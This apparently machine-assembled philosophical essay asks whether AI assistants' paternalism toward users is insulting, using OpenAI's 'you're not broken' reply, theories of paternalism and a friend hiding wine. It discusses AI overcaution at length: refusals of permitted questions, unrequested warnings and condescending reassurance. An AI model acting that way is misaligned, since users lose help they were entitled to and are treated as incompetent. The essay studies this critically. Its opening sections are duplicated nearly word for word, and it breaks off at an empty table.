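# Humanlike AI assistants and whether their paternalism passes judgment on the user

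## A disputed reply and the questions it raises

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language, in the voice of a character with a name, a manner and what look like opinions. People ask them about their health, money and love lives, and sometimes the assistant withholds an answer for the user's own good, adds a warning nobody asked for, or tells the user to calm down. Philosophers call this paternalism. Between people it often offends, because it seems to express a low opinion of the other person. It is harder to say whether an AI assistant's paternalism expresses any such opinion, and whose opinion that would be.

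### The San Francisco reply

In March 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was replacing a model named GPT-5.2 Instant. Its announcement of the successor, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), included a sample question, "why can't i find love in san francisco", with the old model's answer. The answer began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then gave a fairly ordinary list of reasons: too many men in some age groups, engineers who work sixty-hour weeks, people who expect to leave town within eighteen months, and dating apps that keep everyone browsing. Further down, the assistant consoled the user again, writing that none of the likely explanations "mean you're unlovable", and offered to "diagnose this properly" if the user would supply some details.

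The question is eight words long and doesn't indicate how the person feels. Many people who type it probably are sad, but others are annoyed with the city or curious. The assistant assumed a particular kind of sadness and responded to a fear the user had not voiced. Telling someone that they are not broken also raises the possibility that they might be, so the reassurance can hurt even though its literal meaning is kind.

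Users had been complaining about such replies for a while. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, people on Reddit felt "infantilized" by an assistant that assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions. 9to5Mac noted that the stock phrases had become a source of memes. Some of the irritation dated from the model's release in December 2025, when TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a 'step backwards' by disappointed early users* quoted the comment "Too corporate, too 'safe'". TechRadar also cautioned that unhappy users are louder than the rest of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The same caution applies to all of this coverage, which shows that some people took offence but not how many.

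OpenAI conceded that the old model's tone could come across as "overbearing or making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." 9to5Google took this to mean that answers to personal questions would sound less "forceful or paternal". The concession covers only how the tone came across. OpenAI did not say that the model or the company had formed a view of anyone. The new model's sample answer drops the opening line but keeps some of the reassurance.

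### Paternalism and condescension

Paternalism means interfering with a person, or bypassing their judgment, for that person's own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for an act or omission to be paternalistic: it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and it is done only because the one doing it believes it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, by Bengtson and Midtgaard, uses a similar definition but puts more weight on bypassing a person's agency or judgment. Examples of paternalism include seat-belt laws and a doctor keeping a diagnosis from a patient. Neither definition implies that paternalism is wrong, which would need a further argument.

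Condescension means treating someone, in tone or in deed, as less able to understand or decide than oneself. Computational linguists need a working definition because they train software to detect it. *UMass PCL at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (2022) counts talking down to people, placing oneself above them, and describing them charitably to raise compassion as condescension. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) adds that such language is often unconscious and lacks open aggression. Both papers draw on *Don't Patronize Me!* (2020), a collection of annotated texts about vulnerable groups. One typical passage in it urges comfortable families to "adopt poor families". Writing about the poor is quite different from chatting with a software engineer about dating, but "you're not broken" can still fairly be described as charity from slightly above.

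Paternalism and condescension can occur separately. A seat-belt law is paternalistic without taking any tone, while an expert who answers a question fully but with a sneer is condescending and interferes with nothing. It therefore helps to ask which charge fits each kind of reply that people object to.

Suppose a user asks how many days a healthy adult can go without food, and the assistant refuses to answer because fasting might hurt the user. Dworkin lists withholding information as a clear case of interference, provided the person has a right to that information. Does anyone have a right to an answer from a chatbot? Dworkin discusses a father who doubts one child's financial sense and so leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear that the father interfered with any liberty.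 But he clearly distrusts the child, and I expect the child would mind.

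## A disputed reply and the questions it raises

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language, in the voice of a character with a name, a manner and what look like opinions. People ask them about their health, money and love lives, and sometimes the assistant withholds an answer for the user's own good, adds a warning nobody asked for, or tells the user to calm down. Philosophers call this paternalism. Between people it often offends, because it seems to express a low opinion of the person being protected. It is harder to say whether an AI assistant's paternalism expresses such an opinion, and whose opinion that would be.

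### The San Francisco reply

In March 2026, OpenAI was replacing a ChatGPT model named GPT-5.2 Instant. Its announcement of the successor, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), included a sample question, "why can't i find love in san francisco", with the old model's answer. The answer began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then gave a fairly ordinary list of explanations: too many men in some age groups, engineers who work sixty-hour weeks, people who expect to leave town within eighteen months, and dating apps that keep everyone browsing. Further down, it reassured the user again that none of the likely explanations "mean you're unlovable", and it offered to "diagnose this properly" if the user would supply some details.

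The user asked an eight-word question and did not say how they felt. Many people who type it are probably sad, but others are annoyed with the city or curious. The assistant assumed the user was sad, then responded to a fear they had not expressed. Telling someone they are not broken raises the possibility that they are, so the reassurance can hurt even though its literal meaning is kind.

Users had been complaining about replies like this. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, people on Reddit felt "infantilized" by an assistant that assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions. 9to5Mac noted that the stock phrases had become a source of memes. Some users had been unhappy with the model since its release in December 2025, when TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed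 early users* quoted the comment "Too corporate, too 'safe'". TechRadar also cautioned that unhappy users make more noise than the rest of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The same caution applies to all of this coverage, which shows that some people took offence but not how many.

OpenAI conceded that the old model's tone could come across as "overbearing or making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." 9to5Google took this to mean that answers to personal questions would sound less "forceful or paternal". The concession covers only how the tone came across. OpenAI did not say that the model or the company had formed a view of any user.

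### Paternalism and condescension

Paternalism means interfering with a person, or bypassing their judgment, for that person's own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out three conditions. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, if that person has not consented, and if whoever is responsible does it only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. Bengtson and Midtgaard's *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships* uses a similar definition that puts more weight on bypassing a person's agency or judgment. Seat-belt laws qualify, and so does a doctor keeping a diagnosis from a patient. Neither definition implies that paternalism is wrong, which would take a further argument.

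Condescension means speaking or acting as if someone is less able than oneself to understand or decide. Computational linguists need a working definition because they train software to detect it. *UMass PCL at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (2022) includes talking down to people, placing oneself above them, and describing them charitably to raise compassion. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) adds that such language is often unconscious and lacks open aggression. Both papers draw on *Don't Patronize Me!* (2020), a collection of annotated texts about vulnerable groups, in which one passage urges comfortable families to "adopt poor families". Writing about the poor differs from chatting with a stranger about dating, but "you're not broken" can fairly be described as charitable in a slightly superior way.

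Paternalism and condescension can occur separately. A seat-belt law is paternalistic but has no tone, and an expert who sneers while fully answering a question is condescending without interfering in anything. So each kind of reply that people object to needs to be examined on its own.

Suppose a user asks how many days a healthy adult can go without food, and the assistant refuses because fasting might hurt the user. Dworkin lists withholding information as a clear case of interference, but only if the person has a right to the information, and a user may have no right to an answer from a chatbot. Dworkin also discusses a father who doubts one child's financial sense and so leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the first child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear whether the father interfered with any liberty. He still plainly distrusts the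 child, and most children would mind. *Internal and External Paternalism* avoids this problem with a broader definition that covers interference with a person's decision-making, by act or by omission. On that definition, the refusal to answer the question about fasting is paternalistic.

An unrequested warning is less obviously paternalistic, because it adds information and removes no options. Many philosophers have assumed that giving people reasons cannot be paternalistic. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argued that it can be when the speaker acts from distrust of the other person's ability to weigh the reasons, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is the other person's to settle. Telling a walker that the bridge ahead is damaged gives them information they lacked, but telling a nurse who has just asked a technical question about dosage that medicines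 can be dangerous is closer to what Tsai had in mind. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, accepts that such persuasion can be objectionable but argues that the wrong lies in going against the person's will. On that view, a user who has told the assistant to leave out caveats and gets them anyway would have a complaint, whatever the reason for the caveats.

The soothing remark is the hardest to classify. "Stop. Take a breath." tells the user to calm down, for their own benefit, before giving the answer. The user had judged that they needed information, and the assistant substituted its own judgment, so this can count as mild paternalism. "You're not broken" is a weaker case because a full answer came right after it and the user could skip the line, so it is better criticized as condescending.

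A reply is not paternalistic if it is meant to protect somebody else. OpenAI's announcement also includes an example of this, in which a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant offered textbook physics but declined to help anyone hit a real target at long range, on the grounds that this could make a weapon more effective. The people at risk are mainly those downrange. An archer may find the refusal silly or insulting, but the insult would be the suspicion that they might hurt someone, rather than a judgment about whether they can run their own life.

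Real replies often mix the two. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 16 models to 200 harmful requests. One user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them. The model refused, plainly for the victim's sake, then urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. That advice is for the user's good. Li and colleagues argue that such expressions of concern treat the request as a symptom, and so can weigh on the user about as heavily as open condemnation.

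Companies can also have mixed motives. A firm that fears lawsuits or bad press may restrict answers for its own sake, which is not paternalism under Dworkin's third condition, though Dworkin asks whether the word "only" in that condition is too strict. A restriction can also fall on more people than it protects, which Dworkin calls impure paternalism. An example would be a rule against giving anyone detailed advice on fasting, adopted to protect users with eating disorders. Most people refused under that rule would not be the ones it is meant to protect, so a refusal is weaker evidence that the assistant thinks the user can't handle the answer.

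### How a language model comes to speak as a character

The inference tempts people partly because the refusal comes from a someone. That someone, the persona, is a product of two stages of training.

In the first stage, pre-training, developers train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of mostly human writing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain why this teaches the network something about people. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a network that represents the frustration will predict the customer's words better. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make the same point with a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly,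 the network needs some model of what each of them knows and wants. After training on enough text, it can write in the manner of many characters.

At this point there is no assistant, but it is easy to get a rough one. If someone lays out a document as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the network will continue it by writing the Assistant's next line. Researchers in 2021 did this by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. In the second stage, post-training, developers run the network on many such dialogues and adjust it to make the replies they prefer more likely. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the result to an author writing a character in a novel. Developers cannot specify how the character should behave in every situation, and where they haven't, the network draws on what it learned about people.

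That would explain why assistants are so humanlike. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plain-language summary from the company that makes Claude, describes humanlike behaviour as the default, which developers do not have to work to instil. Some of the evidence comes from slips. Asked why humans crave sugar, a Claude model wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and another, running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. It is hard to see why anyone would train a model to say these things. Better evidence comes from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction in a network's internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. This direction already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

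OpenAI's announcement does not explain why GPT-5.2 Instant started telling people that they were not broken. One guess, consistent with this account, is that people in human writing often comfort each other with such phrases, and that training which rewarded care around personal subjects made the character more like a counsellor. Much of the evidence for the account comes from Anthropic's own models, so this explanation of the reply remains a guess.

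### Whose judgment the reply conveys

If the San Francisco reply passes judgment on the user, that judgment could belong to the makers (the company and the people who build and run the product), the assistant (the character), or the system (the trained network together with the instructions and filters around it).

The assistant's makers never saw the question. At most they held a general view of users, such as that people who ask about loneliness often need comfort before facts, and trained the assistant accordingly. Such a view can be condescending, but it is about users as a group. The makers are also the only candidates who uncontroversially have motives, and the ones who can answer a complaint, as OpenAI did.

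When a reply addresses the user as "you", the speaker is the assistant, not the network. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to ascribe beliefs and values to the assistant, as readers do to Linda and David, but more fraught to ascribe them to the network. On this view, it could be true that the assistant thinks the user is fragile, roughly as it is true that David wants the job. Unlike David, though, the assistant talks to real people about themselves, so it is unclear how much of the harmlessness of fiction still applies.

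The system that computes the reply could also respond to cues about the user in ways that no one at the company intended and that the character never mentions. How far it has tendencies of its own is an open question, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions. At one end, the network is like an operating system that merely runs the character, so all goals belong to the character. At the other, it is an alien agent wearing the character as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism picks which character to present, possibly to serve a goal that none of the characters has, such as keeping users engaged.

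In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice saying that a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, then had the network finish the user's sentence. It wrote the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The same network before post-training showed no such lean across the variants they tried. So preferences that one would ascribe to the assistant also affected text in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues do not think observations like this settle much between the positions, and that seems right, but the result is some evidence against treating the character as cleanly separate from the network.

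The wording of a reply can point a user towards one candidate or another. Li and colleagues sorted refusals by the reason given. An appeal to company rules places responsibility on an outside authority, and a plea of inability places it on the assistant. An appeal to ethics faults the request and presents the verdict as the assistant's own. Of the refusals they studied, 70% appealed to ethics, 6% to policy and 1% to inability, and 23% gave no reason. In about 2% of all cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned an error, so no character spoke. The requests were all harmful, so the figures are weak evidence of how assistants handle questions about dating. They also describe only the wording of refusals, not their causes, and a model may phrase its makers' rule as its own conviction. But they do suggest that users who take a refusal as the assistant's personal verdict are usually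 reading the wording correctly.

### Being reasoned with and being managed

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963) gives the classic explanation of why people might care whose judgment is behind an answer, even if the answer is the same length either way. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but in the second case I will feel a resentment that I would not feel in the first. Resentment depends on whether the other person's action shows goodwill, contempt or indifference. Strawson added that in some cases, such as insult, the injury lies mainly or entirely in the attitude shown.

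The San Francisco reply looks like such a case. The user got an answer and lost a few seconds, so if the reply wronged them, the wrong has to lie in an attitude behind the words. If there was no such attitude, it is hard to say what the wrong was, and most of the dispute is about this difficulty.

Strawson also distinguished two stances towards a person. In the participant stance, we treat them as someone to argue with, thank, resent or forgive. In the objective stance, we see them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". The objective stance can include pity and even some kinds of love. We may still talk to the person, but we don't reason *with* them. We naturally take this stance with small children and with people whose minds are badly disturbed, but Strawson noticed that we can also take it towards ordinary adults, to escape the strain of involvement, out of curiosity,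 or as an aid to policy.

"An aid to policy" describes the makers' position rather well. A company that sets rules for hundreds of millions of conversations has to think of its users as a population, some of whom are in crisis. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma: doing what a distressed user asks may enable harm, while overriding the user undermines their autonomy and erodes trust, and overly restrictive replies drive people to leave or look for workarounds. Planning on that scale isn't insulting, but it becomes a problem when the plan is applied to one person by a character who seems to be taking part in a conversation, because the user came to take part too and finds they are being managed. *PsychoSafe* (2026) treats receiving a refusal as a social interaction in which the user's autonomy and sense of being understood are at stake, and the same is true of being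 told to breathe.

Strawson's two kinds of excuse also apply here. "He didn't know" is a reason to stop resenting one act while still treating the agent as a responsible person, whereas "He's only a child" is a reason to stop expecting goodwill from the agent in the ordinary way. A defender of the assistant could say that it had only eight words to go on, or that it is only a machine. These defences are hard to combine, because the first implies that the assistant is the kind of thing that could have given offence and the second implies that it is not.

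### The order of the questions

Answering the questions in a particular order can save effort in a case like this one, because an early answer often makes a later question unnecessary or changes what would count as evidence.

1. For whose sake did the assistant intervene, and what did the intervention cost the user? If the answer is "for other people's sake", the complaint is about suspicion, and most of what follows does not apply.
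2. What makes paternalism insulting: the distrust that moves it, or what the act says about the person regardless of motive? On the first view someone has to find the distrust somewhere. On the second, the words and their setting may be enough.
3. What does the humanlike character add? The same sentence printed on a leaflet might bother nobody.
4. Would a different user have received the same reply? If everyone who asks about love in San Francisco hears that they are not broken, it is hard to call the line a verdict on any one of them.
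5. Does the model hold information about this user in its internal activity, and does that information change the reply?
6. If so, does it amount to a judgment that the user cannot understand or decide? A guess at someone's age is not yet an opinion of their competence.
7. Can the makers, the assistant or the system be disrespectful in the relevant sense? The answer may differ for each.
8. Is resentment fitting, meaning that its object really has the bad will that resentment sees in it, and if so, who is that object?
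9. Could the assistant have given the same help, or the same refusal, in words that left the user's competence alone? A company can act on this one while the others are still in dispute.

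## Choosing a standard for when paternalism is an insult

Philosophers who agree that paternalism is insulting disagree about whether the insult lies in the paternalist's distrust or in what the act conveys. The difference rarely matters between people, because someone who acts as if you can't look after yourself usually believes it. But an AI assistant can act that way without believing it, so the choice of standard could decide whether its paternalism is an insult before anyone has examined the assistant.

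### A friend who hides the wine

In January, Ruth told her friend Owen that she wanted to drink less during the week. In March he is staying with her. One Wednesday, after a bad day at work, she goes to open a bottle she bought at the weekend and can't find it. Owen has put it in the cellar behind some paint tins. When she asks, he says he thought she would regret it in the morning.

Ruth loses very little, since she can fetch the bottle or walk to the shop. But it is her wine and her evening, and many people in her place would be annoyed. Some would mind the remark about regret more than the trip to the cellar.

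### Distrust as the source of the insult

On a motive-based account, paternalism is wrong because of the distrust of another's judgment that moves the paternalist. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in a 2000 article on contract law. She gave four conditions, which Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, quotes in full. A treats B paternalistically if:

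- A's behaviour aims to affect B, or the area of life that B is entitled to run
- A's judgment or agency takes the place of B's
- the matter concerns B's own interests, or something else legitimately under B's control
- A does this because she regards her judgment or agency as better than B's in some respect, or as likely to be.

Owen meets all four. He does so even though Ruth also wants to drink less, because he can share her aim and still distrust her willpower. Begon (2016) explains in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that Shiffrin would count it as paternalism to hide the cigarettes of someone who has decided to quit smoking. Paternalism in Shiffrin's sense also doesn't require forcing anything on anyone. Someone who refuses to help a friend put up shelves is being paternalistic if they refuse because the friend ought to learn carpentry and won't do so without a push, but not if they refuse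 because they are busy. An assistant's refusal could be paternalistic in the same way.

More controversially, Shiffrin dropped the requirement that the paternalist act for the other person's good. In one of her examples, a park ranger stops a climber because an accident would devastate the climber's spouse. In another, someone at a conference interrupts a colleague to put the colleague's question better. Begon notes that few people share Shiffrin's intuitions about these cases. Jonathan Quong's *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) restored the requirement. For Quong, A must be trying to improve B's welfare, interests or values, and must be motivated by a negative judgment about B's ability to advance them. If Owen had hidden the bottle for the sake of Ruth's teenage son, who worries when she drinks, the act could still be paternalism on Shiffrin's account but not on Quong's.

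The abilities Quong has in mind are practical reasoning, willpower and the management of emotions. Blameless ignorance is not a lack of any of these, so if the winery had recalled the batch that afternoon and Owen had hidden the bottle before Ruth could have heard, he would not have been judging her abilities. But an assistant that says "Stop. Take a breath." presupposes that the user is having trouble managing their emotions.

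Quong explains what is wrong with paternalism in two ways. On the comparative version, the paternalist trusts his own capacities but not the other person's, so he treats her as having a lower status. On the non-comparative version, he treats an adult as if she lacked, at least for the moment, the ability to pursue her own good rationally. Quong follows John Rawls in treating that ability as part of what makes someone a free and equal citizen, so denying it is demeaning even if the paternalist claims no superiority. Suppose Owen has the same weakness as Ruth and says neither of them can be trusted near an open bottle. He no longer ranks himself above her, but he still treats her as unable to manage her own evening.

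### Whether a low opinion can wrong anyone

One difficulty is that the low opinion may be correct. Owen has known Ruth for years, and if the evidence suggests that she will drink the bottle and regret it, he would have to deceive himself to believe otherwise. David Enoch, as Begon summarises him, holds that we don't wrong people by believing what the evidence supports, even when it suggests that they will choose badly. In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Jonathan Turner similarly objects to Quong that it is hard to see how acting on a well-supported judgment about someone's capacities could be wrong simply because of what the judgment is.

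Enoch thinks the wrong lies in acting on the belief. On his view, Ruth's autonomy gives Owen a reason to disregard his opinion of her when deciding what to do with her wine, even if the opinion is accurate. Philosophers call this an exclusionary reason because it excludes other reasons from consideration instead of outweighing them. If Enoch is right, holding an unflattering view of someone does not in itself wrong them, and a critic has to show that the view affected how they were treated. Peter de Marneffe adds that the view may not even be unflattering, because thinking that someone is about to make a mistake implies only that their rationality is imperfect, which is true of everyone.

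The motive-based side can answer with an argument by Anne-Sofie Greisen Hojlund, cited in Turner (2023), *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, that the moral demands of equality make beliefs of this kind objectionable unless the evidence for them is close to conclusive. Owen might have that much evidence after years of friendship, but a single eight-word question would not be enough to conclude that a stranger was too fragile for a plain answer.

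Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, objects that if paternalism is wrong on its face and we have a duty to reduce wrongness in the world, Quong's account would demand the impossible of us. This objection seems less damaging, because Quong could reject such a demanding duty.

Fox's more basic complaint is that a belief about somebody's abilities can't motivate anything by itself. Believing that the Earth is round doesn't make people set sail unless they also want to reach India. Owen's low opinion of Ruth's willpower might lead him to hide the wine, tease her or pour her a large glass, depending on what he wants. Fox therefore requires that a paternalist act for the person's own sake. Quong's definition covers a perfectly impartial utilitarian who interferes with people to raise total happiness and cares about none of them individually, but Fox's doesn't. A company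 that adjusts an assistant's replies to improve average outcomes across its users could be in a similar position.

### Why kindness still stings

Shiffrin claimed that paternalism delivers a special insult. Fox denies this by distinguishing two kinds of respect. Recognition respect is what we owe someone because of their status, such as being an autonomous adult. Appraisal respect is admiration for being good at something. Anyone who denies that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken but does her no moral wrong. Similarly, Owen owes Ruth control over her own wine but doesn't owe her a high opinion of her willpower. If he insults her, he does so by failing to give her recognition respect. A burglar who took the bottle would fail to give it too, so the insult isn't special to paternalism.

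Fox considers two replies. The first is that interfering with our own welfare is a greater insult because it is the most important area we control. Fox answers that a greater insult need not be a different kind of insult. The second is that paternalism combines both failures of respect. Fox answers that nobody has a moral claim to a good appraisal. These answers seem to weaken the claim that the insult is unique, but much of Shiffrin's account survives them. The burglar treats Ruth as if she didn't matter, while Owen treats her as if she couldn't cope. Ruth could reasonably care about that difference even if both are the same kind of insult.

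Fox then argues that Owen insults Ruth less than the burglar does. By acting for her sake, he acknowledges that she matters. He is also less to blame, partly because concern for others is a sign of good character and partly because we all have a duty to help. That duty sometimes means acting before we are sure help is needed. A burglar who gave the proceeds to the poor might also have some excuse, but it wouldn't lessen the insult to Ruth, because his concern is for other people. In serious cases, the paternalist may have nothing to apologise for. If a friend is feeling particularly low, Fox thinks the right thing to do is lock away the brandy and the firearms.

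People often resent paternalism from those who care about them, which is puzzling if care softens the insult. Fox attributes this resentment to fear for the relationship. Ruth may worry that Owen now pities her and that they can no longer relate as equals. In Fox's example of the interrupted questioner, the questioner might feel more patronised by a friend who rebuked the interrupter and handed back the floor than by the interrupter. If Fox is right, the strength of the feeling reflects the value of the relationship at risk and is a poor guide to the size of the insult.

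This is plausible for friends, but harder to apply to people who resent a chatbot telling them to breathe. Either they feel something like a relationship with it, or they resent it for some other reason. Fox's excuse also applies only when someone really cares about the person. If nothing involved in producing the reply cared about this particular user, the reply would lack what makes Owen's conduct easier to forgive.

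### What the act expresses

On an expressive account, paternalism is wrong because of what the act conveys about the person, whatever the actor thinks. According to Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), an act is paternalistic if it provides some benefit, not necessarily a net one, and implicitly expresses the claim that the actor knows better than the other person what will benefit them. Such an act is wrong in the way an insult is wrong, and only to the extent that it is insulting. A stranger who tells you that you dress badly may be correct and has still insulted you. Owen, too, may be correct about Wednesday night and still be insulting.

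Cornell gives several reasons for ignoring motive. One comes from an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson. Alfred wants his sick wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. He is permitted to give it to her, though he is a terrible person for wanting her dead. Cornell concludes that motive affects how we judge the agent but generally doesn't affect whether the act is permissible. Cornell also points out that people can insult each other by accident. Someone who blurts out a hurtful remark they don't believe has still done something wrong, though they are less to blame.

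The remaining reason is that members of a group can have different motives for the same decision. Suppose a legislature requires motorcyclists to wear helmets. Some members want to protect riders from themselves, some want to cut hospital costs, some have taken donations from helmet manufacturers, and others are following their constituents. No single motive lies behind the law, yet riders can sensibly ask whether it is paternalistic. The makers of an AI assistant can have mixed motives too, so an account of paternalism that requires a single motive may be hard to apply to them.

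The argument from Alfred is weaker. A defender of Shiffrin could say that paternalism is like malice, a fault in the agent that doesn't necessarily make the act impermissible. Cornell calls this position plausible, and replies mainly that we also treat paternalism as a reason against doing something, as when legislators oppose a bill because it would be paternalistic. That reply shows that the word has more than one use, but not that a person who feels insulted is wrong to care about what the other party was thinking.

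The expressive account's main strength is that it explains why context matters so much. Cornell compares two husbands of an overworked woman. One cancels her Friday meetings, takes her briefcase out of her hands and makes her go sailing for the weekend, which she loves. The other never forces her to do anything, but he hides her phone, gets their daughter to ring the office and "forgets" to pass on messages. Cornell finds the second husband worse, although his wife can resist him more easily, because his conduct expresses a *general* superiority of judgment. Owen hid a single bottle, which is closer to the sailing trip. If he had also moved the corkscrew and left articles about liver disease on the kitchen table, he would be closer to the second husband.

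Who intervenes and whom they single out also matter. Cornell describes a smoker who secretly removes all the cigarettes from a fishing trip so that both he and his friend will have to quit. Because he has the same weakness, he implies less superiority. Similarly, a seat-belt law applies to everyone, including the people who voted for it. By contrast, critics of the 1996 American welfare reform thought its work requirements marked out the poor as shirkers. By this reasoning, an assistant that gave everyone the same caution would insult each user less than one that gave it only to certain people, though constantly repeating the caution would count against the assistant.

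Cornell doesn't think people should take offence at every intervention. We all sometimes misjudge our own interests, and objecting automatically whenever someone suggests we have shows a lack of humility. On this view, Ruth might do well to let one bottle go.

### Accidents and secrets

Turner argues that the expressive account gives the wrong answer when an action's message differs from its motive. In Cornell's own example, a park ranger who wants to protect some delicate lichens puts up a sign prohibiting climbing. The ranger never thinks about climbers, but the climbers know there have been accidents nearby and take the sign as a judgment on their ability to look after themselves. Cornell holds that the ranger has been paternalistic by accident, while Turner thinks the climbers have made an understandable mistake.

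Turner's verdict seems more natural in Ruth's case. Suppose Owen moved the bottle because the kitchen was too warm, and Ruth, remembering their talk in January, assumed the worst. Once he explained, she would probably drop the complaint, or at most wish he had left a note.

The opposite case is a bigger problem for Cornell's account. Turner imagines a government that has never restricted anyone's choices for their own good. Its ministers secretly come to believe that smokers need protecting from themselves and ban smoking in public places, but they talk only about the health of non-smokers. Given the government's record, nobody suspects the real reason, so the ban expresses nothing insulting. On the expressive account, the ban isn't paternalistic, and an insider who called it paternalistic would be mistaken. Or suppose Owen offers to buy the wine, doesn't buy it, and tells Ruth that the shop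 had run out. If she learned the truth, she would be angry about the lie, but surely also about his opinion of her.

Turner also objects that the theory makes paternalism a failure of communication. A skilful government could persuade its citizens over several decades that paternalistic policies are a sign of respect. The policies would restrict citizens just as much, and officials would think just as little of their judgment, but under the theory the insult would be gone. An AI company could similarly remove the insult by rewording its assistant's refusals, without changing its view of users.

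Cornell offers a partial reply. What an act expresses depends on the justifications available for it, and some justifications don't remove the insult. Turner takes the expressive account to imply that a helmet law would stop being paternalistic if a government sincerely and plausibly justified it by public health costs. Cornell denies this. Telling riders that their bad choices are expensive for everyone else still implies that they choose badly, and it is colder than the original message. Daylight saving time is different, because the government can honestly tell each citizen that nobody could shift the whole country's timetable alone. So good publicity isn't enough to change the message. This reply doesn't help with the secret smoking ban, where a respectable justification was available. A defender of the expressive account probably has to say that the government deceived the smokers without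 insulting them.

Turner admits that none of this refutes the theory, but offers a good diagnosis of why it goes wrong. An act can express an attitude by revealing it, as when someone slams down a book in anger. It can also carry a message regardless of what the person thinks, as flying the Confederate battle flag does. Cornell's account relies on the second kind of expression, but Turner thinks people who resent paternalism are reacting to the first, and that their reaction amounts to asking, "Is that how you think of me?!" If they know the answer is no, the expression alone matters "not much", at least for paternalism. Turner allows that an expression with no bad attitude behind it can still be serious, for instance if it is very insulting or makes contempt for a group seem normal.

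Turner would explain the wrong of paternalism by the loss of autonomy, which depends on how forceful the interference is, how many choices it affects and how valuable those choices are. This explains the case of the two husbands well, since the second one interferes with his wife's whole working life. It explains the San Francisco reply poorly, since that reply took no options away from the user.

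### When the message is that the person matters

The examples so far have involved a low view of someone's reasoning or willpower. *Self-Respect Paternalism* (Midtgaard, 2022) considers interference with people who think too little of themselves. Suppose that many women decline to vote because they believe men are more important, and that legislators make voting compulsory for them to strengthen their self-respect. The legislators hold a negative belief about how the women see their own worth, not about their ability to reason.

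Midtgaard accepts that this is still wrong in one respect, since the legislators act as if they knew better and take over a decision that belongs to the women. But Midtgaard claims that it isn't insulting *all things considered*, provided that the interference is necessary to establish or preserve important parts of the person's autonomy and that its rationale treats them as an equal. Midtgaard illustrates the second condition with Elizabeth Anderson's comparison of two reasons for compulsory insurance. A government could justify the same insurance by telling citizens that they are too stupid to run their own lives, or that each of them has a worth nobody may disregard. Anderson thinks that paternalists can give only the first reason, while Midtgaard argues that some can sincerely give the second.

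Midtgaard considers a woman who, after careful thought, joins a religion that puts men's interests above women's. She would very likely feel insulted if others tried to change her mind. Midtgaard replies that whether something is an insult depends on whether people have good reason to feel insulted, not on whether they feel that way. Fox also requires that the offence be reasonable, and some condition like this is needed because some people take offence at everything. But here it lets the paternalist overrule the woman twice, first about her beliefs and then about whether overruling her was insulting.

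If Ruth drank because she thought her health mattered less than other people's, Owen might have a defence along these lines. The same defence fits "you're not broken" less well, because although the line sounds like support for the user's self-respect, the user had given no sign of needing it. Midtgaard is also concerned with whether people recognise their equal rights and moral worth, which is a different matter from being lovable. Finally, the definition requires the paternalist to have an egalitarian attitude towards the person, so something without attitudes couldn't meet it even if it said the right words.

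### What each account requires of the agent

The accounts were written with people and governments in mind, so applying them to a machine takes some extrapolation. An agent might neither have attitudes nor seem to, like a drinks cabinet with a timer lock. It might only seem to have them, like a recorded message that sounds concerned. Or it might have functional attitudes, meaning internal states that play some of the same roles as human attitudes, whether or not it feels anything. The table shows what follows in each case if the agent interferes with someone, apparently for their own good.

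| Account | What the agent needs | No attitudes | Merely apparent attitudes | Functional attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
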